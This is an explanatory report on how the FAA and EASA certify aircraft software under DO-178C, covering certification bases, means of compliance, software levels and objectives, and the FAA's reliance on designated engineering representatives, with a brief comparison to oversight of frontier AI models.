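# Type certification and delegated engineers as the enforcement behind DO-178C, and whether frontier AI could have an equivalent

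## How aircraft and their software are approved

In aircraft certification, a government body decides whether an aircraft's design is safe, whether the manufacturer can build to that design, and whether each finished aircraft is fit to fly. Airliners depend on software to fly, navigate and run their engines, so certification covers the software too. Authorities judge that software against DO-178C, a document written by a joint committee of two standards bodies, though no regulation requires manufacturers to use it.

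Government bodies called certification authorities approve aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency of the US Department of Transportation, certifies aircraft in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has done so for the European Union since 2003, and it also covers Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, for a total of 31 member states according to EASA's *From idea to the sky*. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, must show that its aircraft meets the rules, and the authority decides whether it has done so.

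### Design, factory, aircraft

Congress set out three separate approvals in the United States Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* (2019).

A type certificate is the FAA's approval of a design. The agency's Administrator "shall" issue one on finding that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly, and meets the agency's regulations and minimum standards. The Administrator has no basis for issuing a certificate without that finding, but an applicant whose design meets the standards is entitled to one. The Administrator can also run any tests needed for safety or require the applicant to run them.

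A production certificate approves a manufacturer's system for building a design that already has a type certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the agency audits the company's organization, facilities and quality system before issuing one. A manufacturer can build without this certificate for up to six months after receiving the type certificate, but during that time it must submit every product to the FAA for inspection, and the agency warns that its limited resources may cause delays.

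An airworthiness certificate approves a single registered aircraft. The owner applies, and the FAA issues the certificate if the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. Under the rules in the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification of Aircraft*, the agency can revoke the certificate if the aircraft no longer matches its approved design or is no longer airworthy. In Europe, EASA leaves the certification of individual aircraft to national authorities. An American airline with forty aircraft of one model would typically have one type certificate and forty airworthiness certificates covering them.

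The three approvals depend on one another. Only a company that holds a type certificate, or has rights to one, can apply for a production certificate, and no aircraft can conform to a type certificate that does not exist. An authority that withholds approval of the design therefore blocks everything downstream of it. (The FAA does issue special airworthiness certificates, for test flying among other purposes, but nobody can build an airliner business on those.)

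The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the work toward a first certificate into seven phases, from a first briefing to approval of the factory, and EASA's *Aircraft certification* divides EASA's part into four steps. Both processes work in much the same way. The applicant presents the project, the authority decides which rules apply, the two agree how the applicant will show that it meets each one, and then the applicant tests and documents while the authority checks. EASA says the process usually takes five to seven years for a large aircraft.

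Even a change to an existing model can take a lot of work to approve. When Airbus added a new fuel tank inside the fuselage of the A321 to make the longer-range A321XLR, its experts and EASA's held over 400 joint meetings. Three test aircraft flew 900 hours, and the two sides reviewed and signed off more than 500 certification documents. EASA's specialists examine such evidence most closely where they judge the risk to be greatest. In the United States, delegates do much of the checking; they are private engineers and company employees who act for the FAA.

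### What DO-178C is

Aviation authorities approve software as part of the aircraft, engine or propeller that carries it, or as part of a standard item of equipment with its own authorization, rather than issuing it a separate certificate. They assess it using DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, which began as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics in the United States, wrote the document with EUROCAE, the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment. EUROCAE publishes its version as ED-12C, which the FAA and EASA recognize as equivalent. Neither RTCA nor EUROCAE is a regulator, and their joint committees settle the text by consensus.

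RTCA published DO-178 in 1982, DO-178A in 1985, DO-178B in December 1992 and DO-178C in December 2011. The 1982 text sorted software into three categories (critical, essential and non-essential), DO-178A numbered its levels 1 to 3, and DO-178B introduced the letters that engineers use today. The old labels still matter because manufacturers still modify and reuse software from those years. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the advisory circular that recognizes DO-178C, includes a table for converting the old levels to the new ones.

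DO-178C, the most recent revision, took seven years. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), RTCA and EUROCAE set up the joint committee in December 2004 and told its members to keep the existing approach, stay independent of any particular technology, and consider the economic impact of changes without compromising safety. They wanted to modernize the document "without raising the bar" because they thought DO-178B already struck the right balance between a manufacturer's effort and the resulting confidence in its software. Pothon is a consultant, and his reviewers included engineers from Airbus and the toolmaker AdaCore, so this is the industry's judgment of its own standard. Two decades of use give that judgment some weight, but Pothon offers no measurements to support it.

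### Software levels

The amount of work DO-178C requires depends on the software's level, graded from A to E. Safety engineers assess how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft and the people in it, and the worst effect determines the level of the software behind that function. Each level has a set of objectives, which are statements that must be true of the project before the applicant can claim compliance. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C and 26 for D. Some objectives also require independence, meaning that someone other than the person who produced the work must check it.

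| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew under severe strain | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much higher crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly smaller safety margin, some inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
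| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A, for software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, has only two more objectives than level B, for software whose failure could injure people aboard. But twelve more of level A's objectives require independence, so the difference between the two levels is largely how often a second person has to check the work. The number of objectives falls much more between levels C and D, and at level D the FAA also stops counting the source code as part of the approved design.

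Under DO-178C, an independent reviewer can be a colleague at the same company who did not write the item under review. The certification authority and its delegates provide outside scrutiny. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification (2019)* describes three tiers: developers produce the evidence, designated engineers evaluate it, and the certification authority oversees the evaluators.

DO-178C has more objectives than DO-178B at levels A, B and C, despite the aim of not making the standard stricter. This is partly because the committee spelled out duties that were easy to miss in DO-178B. For example, a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, sometimes generates instructions that correspond to nothing a programmer wrote. At level A, somebody has to verify that extra code. DO-178B implied this duty in its body text but left it out of its tables of objectives,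 and DO-178C lists it.

### Evidence about the process

The FAA describes the guidance as having three parts: objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows the objectives were met. One objective is "Test procedures are correct". To meet it, engineers write the test cases and the procedures for running them. Someone then reviews or analyzes those procedures, perhaps with a tool, and records the findings as the evidence.

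Pothon describes a small error in DO-178B on this point. The standard's table listed the test procedures as the output of the objective. The committee corrected the entry to the results of verification, because the procedures are the input to the check. Even good test procedures don't satisfy the objective unless the company shows that someone checked them.

Other objectives are similar. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance (2025)* reproduces a compliance tool's checklist for the requirements review stage. Its rows include "High-level requirements are verifiable" and "High-level requirements are accurate and consistent", each with a count of attached material and a status.

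None of these objectives sets a permitted failure rate. Under FAA guidance for aircraft systems in general, failures with worse consequences must be less likely, and catastrophic ones must be extremely improbable. DO-178C instead requires more checking of software whose failure would have worse consequences. Software does not wear out. A fault is in the code from the day someone writes it, and it appears only when particular inputs trigger it. Nobody can run enough tests to demonstrate directly that such a fault will appear less than once in many millions of flying hours, so the authorities accept disciplined development as a substitute.

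Despite the amount of paperwork, it is hard to establish whether this is a good substitute. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards (2014)* describes an ideal proof, which would show that meeting the objectives implies correct software. Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center found a related gap while preparing a report for the FAA. DO-178C is meant to guide companies towards software that does its job and gives enough confidence in its safety to satisfy the airworthiness rules, but the text only implies the argument that its objectives deliver this confidence, and the researchers had to reconstruct it. The case for DO-178C, which a whole industry follows, therefore rests heavily on experience and engineering judgment.

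### A voluntary document that nearly everyone follows

On paper, an applicant can show compliance without following DO-178C. The FAA calls the standard an acceptable way of showing compliance but not the only one, and its circular is "not mandatory and does not constitute a regulation". EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also allows an alternative, provided EASA approves it and it is equally safe.

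Hardly anyone takes that option. Pothon writes that industry and authorities around the world have relied on DO-178B since 1992, and *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* describes DO-178C as the standard that aviation authorities worldwide now use. The main exception is a small one, because it still relies on the previous edition of the same document: under certain conditions, the FAA lets companies with proven DO-178B processes keep using them for new software.

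DO-178C is a voluntary standard, but under it the most critical software must meet 71 objectives, 30 of which require a check by a second person. A company that could skip that work without consequence would be under commercial pressure to skip at least some of it. Part of the reason companies do the work is that the standard becomes binding when the applicant and the authority agree to use it to show compliance.

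A broader claim about that route is that software assurance this stringent could not have developed without a single authority that had the power to refuse approval. "Single" here means one authority per jurisdiction. Several certification authorities exist, including the FAA, EASA, and those of Canada and Brazil, and they validate one another's type certificates. But a manufacturer whose design fails to satisfy the FAA cannot take it to a more lenient American agency. To sell in Europe as well, it must also satisfy EASA, so the other authorities add to the approvals a company needs without giving it an easy way around any of them.

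Calling the power to refuse approval a precondition means that without it the industry would not have arrived at anything as demanding as DO-178C, even though manufacturers and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. Evidence that the power helped, or that it came first, would not be enough to establish this. The power could also be necessary without being sufficient. The FAA could legally have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX but approved it, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing everyone on board.

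The claim has drawn interest beyond aviation because of frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. An autopilot has one function, but people use frontier models for tasks as different as writing software and answering medical questions. Much of the safety testing of these models follows policies that their developers wrote and can change. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, also came largely from the industry that uses it, but a manufacturer that is running late cannot drop it without first persuading the authority to accept something else.

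## How a voluntary document becomes binding: certification basis and means of compliance

A manufacturer follows DO-178C because it needs a certificate and has told the authority in writing how it intends to earn one. Congress forbids flight without approval, and FAA regulations set the conditions for approval. The applicant then proposes how it will show that its design meets those conditions, and DO-178C enters the process only through that proposal.

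The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* section makes it illegal to fly a civil aircraft in air commerce without a current airworthiness certificate or in violation of that certificate's terms. Congress adopted the rule in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. It applies to whoever operates the aircraft, usually an airline. An airline won't buy an airliner it can't fly, so the manufacturer needs the FAA's approval of the design.

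The FAA can also fine manufacturers, but a manufacturer that has spent years on a design has far more to lose if the FAA doesn't certify it. Under the U.S. Code, a company that knowingly withholds safety-critical information about an airliner faces a civil penalty of up to $1,000,000 per violation, and one airliner sells for many times that.

### The certification basis: what must be true

The certification basis is the set of legal requirements that a particular design must meet. *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets out how it is determined. Under section 21.17, the applicant must by default meet the requirements in force on the day it applied, plus any special conditions that the FAA adds for that design. The applicant can choose to meet a later amendment, but it must then also meet any other amendment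 that the FAA finds directly related.

Fixing the date means designers don't have to keep up with rules that change while they work. But an application for a transport category aircraft, the class that includes airliners, lasts only five years unless the FAA agreed at the start to a longer period. After that, the company must either apply again or ask for an extension. Under an extension, it must meet the rules in effect on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued.

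Suppose a manufacturer applied for a type certificate in August 2024, a month before the FAA's current system safety rule took effect, and received it in March 2031. The application would have expired in August 2029. To extend it, the manufacturer would have to meet the rules in effect on a date it chose, no earlier than March 2026, so the newer safety rule would apply to a design its engineers had begun under the older one. This can easily happen, since EASA says certifying a large aircraft usually takes five to seven years.

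Under section 21.16, if the FAA finds that its regulations lack adequate standards for a novel or unusual design feature, it writes special conditions, which are rules for that design alone, and sets them at a level of safety equivalent to the general rules. Flight controls needed many special conditions. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, the FAA acknowledged that its regulations had not adequately covered new flight-control technology and that it had been filling the gap project by project. It expects the new rule to reduce the number of special conditions it has to write.

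The FAA can relax the certification basis as well as add to it. Under section 21.21, it can approve a design that does not meet an airworthiness requirement if it finds that other factors provide an equivalent level of safety.

Most projects change an existing aircraft and fall under section 21.101 of the eCFR, *Designation of applicable regulations*, which engineers call the changed product rule. By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the rules in force when the company applies for the change, but the exceptions are wide. The company can use an older version of a requirement if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it does not affect the part in question, or that complying with the newer version would add little to safety or be impractical. That version can't be older than the one already in the type certificate.

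There is a sensible case for these exceptions. Redesigning a proven part to match a new rule costs money and can introduce new faults. The danger is that a manufacturer could make many modest changes, each insignificant alone, and end up with a very different aircraft under very old rules. The regulation guards against this by having the FAA judge each change together with all previous relevant design changes. A change also counts as significant automatically if it abandons the general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. All of these are judgments, and the FAA makes them partly on information from the applicant. (Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a type certificate from the 1960s.)

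### Requirements that cover software without naming it

Two sections of the airworthiness rules for airliners bring software into the certification basis without mentioning it. Section 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function. Section 25.1309 requires equipment to perform as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet if its improper functioning would reduce safety. Other equipment only has to avoid compromising safety, so a seat-back screen may freeze on every flight as long as it does not interfere with anything safety depends on.

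Section 25.1309 then ties the severity of a failure to how often it may happen. The FAA defines the frequencies in words:

| Severity of the failure condition | How rare it must be | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Remote | Not expected in the life of any one aircraft, but possibly several times across a number of them |
| Hazardous | Extremely remote | Possibly a few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type |
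| Catastrophic | Extremely improbable, and never the result of a single failure | Not expected in the total life of all aircraft of the type |

Engineers conventionally read "extremely improbable" as about one chance in a billion for each hour of flight.

A flight-control computer is a system whose program determines whether it performs as intended, so an applicant needs evidence about the program to show that the computer meets section 25.1309. The rule doesn't specify what evidence, but the applicant's safety assessment uses the rule's severity classification to set the software level, which helps determine the evidence needed. The rule's frequencies don't help, because testing can't establish them for coding errors.

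### The means of compliance: how the applicant shows it

Section 21.20 requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable requirement, tell the FAA how it has done so, and certify in a statement that it has complied. A means of compliance is the method used to show that one or more requirements are met, such as a calculation checked by a load test for the strength of a wing. For software it is nearly always DO-178C.

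DO-178C never becomes part of the certification basis. A company that skips one of its objectives breaks no law, because the legal obligation is to meet the regulation, section 25.1309. But the company has failed to show that its system meets that regulation, and without that showing the FAA cannot find the system compliant or issue the certificate.

The FAA's 2017 advisory circular, AC 20-115D, connects DO-178C to the certification rules. Applicants don't have to use the circular, but those that do must follow it "in all applicable respects". Without that condition, a company could claim the FAA's recognition for the standard while skipping the objectives that cost the most, and the FAA would have to judge from scratch whether the rest was good enough.

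Following the circular means satisfying every objective for the software's level and producing all the records that go with them. The applicant sends the FAA a core set of documents and must provide any of the others on request. The amount of work depends on the software level, so the applicant must produce all the records even if the FAA chooses not to involve itself in the project's software at all.

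Following a recognized method does not guarantee approval either. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the companion circular on section 25.1309, is also voluntary. In it, the agency reserves the right to ask for more evidence if it learns of circumstances in which following the guidance would not produce compliance.

### The software plan

The applicant spells out its commitment to DO-178C in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC). Under DO-178C, the applicant writes this plan early, submits it to the authority, resolves any objections and obtains agreement. The plan describes the system and its software, proposes and justifies a software level, explains how the company will develop and check the code, and lists the records it will produce. It must also disclose anything out of the ordinary, such as reused software or an unusual method.

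The plan needs more detail when a company uses techniques beyond ordinary programming. RTCA and EUROCAE published supplements to DO-178C for particular techniques, including model-based development, in which engineers write the design as an executable model. If a company uses supplements, the FAA expects the plan to state which objectives from which documents apply to each software component, and how the planned work will satisfy them. A company that wants to replace some reviews of a model with simulation must identify each affected objective and justify in detail why simulation fully satisfies it.

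For reused software, the company also reviews the service history, including safety-related faults and open problem reports, and plans how to resolve them. If it modifies the code, it must analyze what the change affects and what it has to check again. It then summarizes the results in the plan or in the closing document, the Software Accomplishment Summary. The company can rely on the original approval for unmodified code if the code's service history is acceptable and its original software level is high enough for the new use.

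Once the authority has agreed to the plan, it can check the finished work against that plan. Both sides have reason to argue early, because an objection that the company could settle in the first year by revising a document may require it to retest finished software in the fifth.

Disagreements that the plan can't settle go into issue papers, in which the FAA describes a significant question on a project, records its own position and the applicant's, and tracks the question until they resolve it. Issue papers often deal with methods that published guidance does not yet cover, and machine-learned software would be an obvious candidate. A technique can start out in an issue paper on one project and reach a circular or a supplement later, after several companies have argued the same question with the FAA. Congress treats issue papers as major milestones. If one stays open past the agreed deadline,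 it goes automatically to managers at both the FAA and the applicant.

### Why few companies propose an alternative

A company that wants to use another method in place of DO-178C needs an alternative means of compliance. Its design still meets the requirement, but the company shows this in an unusual way. This is easy to confuse with an equivalent level of safety, which applies when a design does not meet some requirement and other features make up for it.

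EASA's acceptable means of compliance, AMC 20-115D, requires any alternative method to provide equivalent safety and meet the underlying requirements. EASA approves each alternative for one product at a time.

Showing equivalence is the hard part, because DO-178C sets no failure rate for another method to match. A company proposing an alternative has to argue that it gives as much confidence as DO-178C, though nobody has measured how much confidence DO-178C gives. NASA researchers had to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C before they could examine it. The company would have to do much the same, then make a second argument for its own method.

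Even if the company succeeds, it gains little, because EASA's approval covers one product and the company must make its case again for the next one. Its engineers, its suppliers and the people who will review the work already know DO-178C. A cheaper method would have to save a great deal to justify the risk that the authority rejects it late in the project.

The authorities accept DO-178B more readily, and their conditions for it indicate what reassures them. The company's DO-178B process must have no known deficiencies, must already have produced software at the same level or higher for a certified product, and must not have changed significantly. The company also may not claim that the result satisfies DO-178C. These conditions concern track record, which a new method lacks.

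Because the rule puts the whole burden of proof on anyone proposing a new method, it would protect a mediocre standard as well as a good one. It therefore doesn't prove that DO-178C is better than the methods that are never evaluated. It does prevent a manufacturer from passing off less rigorous work as an alternative method.

### The European route, and accepting another authority's findings

EASA follows the same steps under different names. Its certification specifications for large aeroplanes, CS-25, correspond to the American rules for airliners and have their own section 25.1309. AMC 20-115D is the equivalent of the American circular. EASA writes a certification review item where the FAA writes an issue paper, and it publishes more general guidance on a technique in certification memoranda.

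Europe and the United States wrote their two software documents to match as closely as practical, so a company can prepare one body of evidence for both. The system safety rules took much longer to align. FAA advisory groups began work on common text in the 1990s. EASA adopted much of it in October 2003 and added criteria for hidden failures in January 2020. Almost every organization that commented on the FAA's proposal asked the agency to move closer to Europe's text, and it did. The FAA's version took effect in September 2024. Where the rules still differ, a manufacturer that wants approval from both must meet both sets of rules or obtain an exemption or similar relief.

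Aviation authorities rely partly on each other's certification work. Under section 21.29, the FAA may issue a type certificate for an imported aircraft if the United States has an agreement with the country responsible for the design and that country's authority certifies that it has examined and tested the aircraft and found that it meets the requirements. These can be the American requirements, or the other country's own requirements plus any the FAA adds to reach equivalent safety. The applicant must also supply technical data. EASA validates American certificates in a similar way.

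These agreements let one authority rely on another's findings while still making its own decision. Under the eCFR text, the FAA "may" issue a certificate for an imported aircraft, whereas an applicant whose aircraft goes through the full American process is "entitled" to one. A software team that uses an unorthodox means of compliance therefore has to satisfy its home authority and then defend the method to the authority in every foreign market the company wants to enter.

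### A flight-control function from hazard to finding

In a hypothetical airliner, a computer connects the pilot's stick to the elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up and down. Its software converts stick movements into elevator positions and automatically lowers the nose if the aircraft flies too slowly.

Safety engineers first identify how the function could fail and how severe each failure would be. If it stopped working and warned the crew, they would switch to a backup and work harder for the rest of the flight, which the engineers might classify as major. If it commanded full nose-down shortly after takeoff, the crew would have no time to recover and the aircraft would be destroyed, so that failure condition is catastrophic. The worst case determines the function's classification.

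**Certification basis.** Under section 25.1309, the false nose-down command must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. Section 25.671 also requires the aircraft to remain capable of safe flight and landing after any single failure in the flight control system. Because the software can lower the nose without a command from the crew, the U.S. Code also requires the applicant to give the FAA the system's design details, failure modes and safety assessment.

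**Software level.** The company installs three computers that compare results, so that two can outvote one with a broken chip. If all three run the same program, a mistake in it will make them all produce the same wrong command, and the vote won't catch it. The extra computers therefore don't justify a lower software level, and the software needs level A. A manufacturer can sometimes justify a lower level for part of a system by having separate teams write different software for a backup, but in this example the company has not done so.

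**Objectives.** Level A brings all 71 objectives. One concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the decisions in the code. Say the software lowers the nose if the aircraft is airborne and its speed reading is valid, or if a test switch is on. With three conditions there are eight possible combinations. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same, and four combinations are enough for that:

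| Airborne | Speed reading valid | Test switch on | Nose lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the top two rows isolates the "airborne" condition, comparing the first and third isolates the speed reading, and comparing the bottom two isolates the switch. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the second and third rows would expose the mistake. A large program contains thousands of such decisions, and a second person must check the coverage results, which partly explains why level A is expensive.

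In its plan, the company proposes level A and DO-178C, with the supplement for model-based development. It also proposes to use simulation in place of some reviews. Suppose the FAA's reviewer accepts simulation for most of the objectives but not for one, because it would not show that the model is free of functions nobody asked for. The company adds a manual review to the plan, and the FAA agrees.

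Two years later the company submits its accomplishment summary, which describes how the work compared with the plan and lists any known problems that remain. An FAA engineer or a delegate samples the records behind it. If the records are satisfactory, that person accepts the software evidence as part of the showing of compliance with section 25.1309, alongside the analysis of hardware failures. The resulting finding of compliance means that the system meets the regulation, but it doesn't establish that the software is free of errors.

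### Where the authority can say no

The FAA could have stopped this project at any of these steps:

| Step | What the FAA can refuse | What the applicant must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Certification basis | To treat the existing rules as adequate for a novel feature | Meet special conditions |
| Safety assessment | The severity given to a failure | Reclassify it, and usually raise the software level |
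| Software plan | The proposed means of compliance | Revise the plan or return to DO-178C |
| Evidence | A finding of compliance | Produce more evidence or fix the software |
| Complete design | The type certificate | Change the design |
| Each finished aircraft | The airworthiness certificate | Make the aircraft match its approved design |

Most refusals at the upper steps take the form of questions and requests for more data, and the company usually gives way because of what could happen at the lower steps. The applicant must also allow the FAA to make any inspection or test it needs to determine compliance, and it may not change an item between showing that it conforms to the design and presenting it for an FAA test.

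The FAA also judges the design as a whole. Under section 21.21, even a design that meets every listed requirement gets a certificate only if the FAA finds that no feature or characteristic makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. A manufacturer therefore cannot defend a dangerous feature by arguing that it breaks no specific rule.

An applicant that has shown everything the rules require is entitled to its certificate, so the FAA has to tie a refusal to a requirement or to a safety finding. Applicants can appeal a compliance decision within the FAA, up to the Administrator, who can decline to hear the case. FAA employees directly involved in the disputed work can also appeal, which gives an engineer overruled by managers a formal way to object. Congress barred the courts from reviewing the results of these appeals, so a manufacturer that loses one has to fix the problem or persuade the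 FAA to change its decision.

The FAA can still amend or revoke the type certificate after approval. If the elevator function later malfunctions in a way that interferes with normal control, the company must report it within 24 hours of determining that this happened.

All of these powers depend on someone noticing that a classification is too low or a test record is inadequate. In the United States, that person is often a delegate, whom the applicant pays.

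## Designated engineering representatives: approval by individual engineers

A designated engineering representative (DER) is a private engineer appointed by the FAA to approve engineering data, such as data for flight controls. The DER may work in the same building as the engineer who produced the data. Within the limits of the appointment, a DER's signature on a specific form counts as a finding of compliance.

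### The legal basis

According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook* (2017), section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the FAA Administrator designate a qualified private person, or an employee working under that person, to do the examination, testing and inspection needed before the FAA issues a certificate. The FAA keeps control of the requirements and their interpretation.

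The FAA's regulation *Designated engineering representatives* (section 183.29 in the eCFR) lists nine technical fields, from structures to aircraft noise, but not software. A program that moves an aircraft's elevators falls most naturally under systems and equipment. Representatives in that field may approve engineering information "within limits prescribed by and under the general supervision of the Administrator", and almost the same words appear under all nine fields.

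The regulation doesn't define general supervision, and in practice the FAA decides how closely to check a DER's work. A DER needs the FAA's authorization before working on any certification project, usually through a delegation plan within the project's certification plan. According to an undated draft revision of the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representative (DER) Handbook*, an FAA engineer can give a submission a cursory look or a complete evaluation, depending partly on the agency's confidence in the company and its designees. The draft requires a DER to review all the pertinent data regardless of such confidence.

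### Who becomes a DER

An engineer applies to an FAA certification office to become a designated engineering representative (DER), and the office's manager or deputy manager decides. The FAA treats the appointment as a privilege, so it can turn down a qualified applicant. According to the FAA's *Designated Engineering Representatives (DER)*, candidates need an engineering degree or the equivalent, and each DER answers to an FAA specialist in the same discipline. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009), a study of how the FAA certifies aircraft, reports that manufacturers usually nominate their own DERs, who typically have 15 to 20 years' experience and hold key technical positions on the aircraft they assess.

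A company DER can approve data only for their employer and loses the appointment when they leave the company. A consultant DER can work for any client. One engineer can hold both appointments under separate certificates, and the FAA recommends that the engineer tell their employer.

Company DERs are in the more awkward position because their employer pays them and keeps the file of forms they have signed. The government does not protect DERs from lawsuits over decisions they make on its behalf, so the FAA suggests that company DERs ask about their employer's policy on covering them. The company must give its DERs enough independence to be objective, and a DER must report any pressure to approve data.

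### Approving data

When a DER finds that engineering data shows compliance with a requirement, the FAA calls this a DER approval. The approval covers only the data. A DER can approve the analysis showing that an elevator hinge will bear its load, but the FAA approves the aircraft's design by issuing the type certificate.

Some DERs can only recommend approval, and someone with fuller authority makes the finding. Recommending takes just as much work, because the DER must make the same determination as for an approval. Under the 2017 handbook, an otherwise qualified engineer who has little experience working with the FAA can start this way for up to two years. The agency then either grants the authority to approve or ends the appointment. A DER who already has that authority can't use a recommendation to avoid a difficult decision. They must raise the problem with the FAA and explain in writing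 why the agency should decide.

DERs can approve data only on FAA Form 8110-3, the *Statement of Compliance with Airworthiness Standards*. The form lists each document by title and revision, and each regulation by section and amendment. A DER can ask other engineers to help evaluate the data but takes responsibility for all of it by signing. A DER's signature on a company drawing or letter does not count as FAA approval.

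The FAA has no official procedure for withdrawing a form. A DER who discovers a mistake during a project works with the company and the FAA to correct it. If the FAA has already issued the certificate, the DER must report the error to the agency, which tells the certificate holder. Once a mechanic has installed a repair based on faulty data, the only formal remedy is an airworthiness directive, an order that only the FAA can issue to correct an unsafe condition.

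### What the FAA keeps for itself

Individual DERs cannot set the certification basis, write special conditions, grant exemptions or accept an equivalent level of safety. They also cannot issue type certificates, declare a condition unsafe or interpret an unclear regulation. A DER therefore judges whether evidence meets a requirement after the FAA has decided what the requirement is. If a design uses unproven technology, the company must ask the FAA whether a DER should make the finding.

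A DER may help the employer work out whether a design change is minor, but only as the company's representative. The FAA accepts or rejects the answer. The same engineer may thus represent the company at some times and the government at others.

The FAA's list of reserved decisions used to be longer, because earlier editions of the handbook included the tasks that the agency typically kept in each technical field. The 2017 edition dropped those tasks and instead has FAA staff weigh the risk of the task, the designee and the project, along with the task's "political sensitivity". This lets the FAA concentrate on what matters most in each project, but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the agency has kept the right tasks.

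### The four software reviews

The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) set out four software reviews, which engineers call stages of involvement. The FAA wrote this order for DO-178B, the edition then in use. The agency can conduct the reviews itself or delegate them to a DER, and it often delegates. Because the standard mostly concerns how a company develops its software, the reviews take place throughout development, while the company can still correct its methods.

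At each review, the reviewer relies mainly on sampling, using a representative set of records to judge everything the company has produced so far. On the hypothetical airliner whose software can lower the nose by itself, a reviewer might pick the requirement that defines when it does so and trace it through the design, source code, machine instructions, tests and test results. A break anywhere in that trace would be a reason to suspect that other requirements have the same problem.

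The planning review takes place once the company has finished its software plans and checked them internally. The reviewer judges whether following the plans would satisfy every objective, and examines the safety assessment and the proposed software level.

By the development review, the company typically has at least half of its requirements, design and code ready. The reviewer checks whether the programmers are following the plans. The company and the FAA can also agree in writing on changes to the plans.

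The verification review takes place when at least half of the test data is ready. The reviewer checks whether the tests cover the requirements and exercise the code as thoroughly as its software level requires.

The final review follows the last build of the software. The reviewer confirms that the company has completed its testing, dealt with its problem reports, and accurately described the finished product in the accomplishment summary.

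Some projects combine reviews and others need more than four.

In a software review, a "finding" is a failure to show that the software meets one or more DO-178B objectives, which is almost the opposite of the "finding of compliance" a company wants from the rest of certification. An "observation" is a possible improvement to the company's process, and the company doesn't have to act on it to get approval. At level A, a missing record of an independent check would be a finding, while a confusing way of naming test files would probably be an observation.

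The reviewer records every item examined and its version, and explains why any objective was not met. The team conducting an FAA on-site review presents the results in an exit briefing and sends the company a written report within six weeks.

The FAA has since loosened this scheme. An interim edition of its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) cut part of the review chapter "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), which also covers DO-178C, no longer names the four stages or defines findings and observations, and it leaves open whether the FAA or its delegates will hold any reviews. It still makes sampling the primary means of assessing compliance. This is hard to reconcile with the draft handbook, which would require a DER to review all pertinent data completely before making a determination.

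### When FAA staff attend

The 2003 order graded the FAA's involvement in a software project as high, medium or low:

| FAA involvement | On-site reviews | What a DER may do |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least two recommended | Mostly recommend approval |
| Medium | At least one, with most other checking done at a desk | Recommend approval of the software plan and accomplishment summary; approve other data |
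| Low | None | Recommend approval of the software plan; approve everything else |

The FAA kept the authority to approve the software plan even on projects where it was least involved, so it still settled the terms of the work when it left most of the checking to a DER.

Level A software got high or medium FAA involvement, and level D normally got low involvement unless the project raised a question of FAA policy. For levels A to C, a worksheet scored the company, the system and the designees, and a higher score meant less FAA involvement. The FAA engineer, the project's DER and the applicant worked out the grade together, so the company had a say in how closely the FAA would supervise it. The 2018 order keeps the worksheets as optional examples.

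FAA workload also mattered. The 2003 order warned engineers that committing to several high-involvement projects at once might not be practical, especially if they had to travel to remote sites. If travel money ran short, an engineer could use the worksheet to argue for more.

### Why the FAA delegates

A level A program must meet 71 objectives, each with its own evidence, and an airliner has many programs, as well as its structure, engines and wiring. Certifying one added fuel tank on the A321 produced more than 500 documents. The FAA has never employed enough engineers to examine all this material. Manufacturers pay most of the cost of DERs, so the FAA can appoint many more of them than it could hire. AINonline's *GAO report urges better FAA oversight of designees* (2007) traces the use of designees to the 1920s.

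Downer cites a 1993 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of DERs under the FAA's two main certification branches grew by 330 percent, while the number of certification staff grew by 31 percent. There were about three designees for each FAA employee in March 1980 and eleven in 1992. Some sections that handled the most complex systems had more than thirty.

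Total counts from later years are less useful here. The GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2004) counted about 13,600 designees in 18 programs, including the doctors who examine pilots. Downer gives a similar total of 13,400 for 2004 and calls them all DERs, although he describes their work as including medical examinations.

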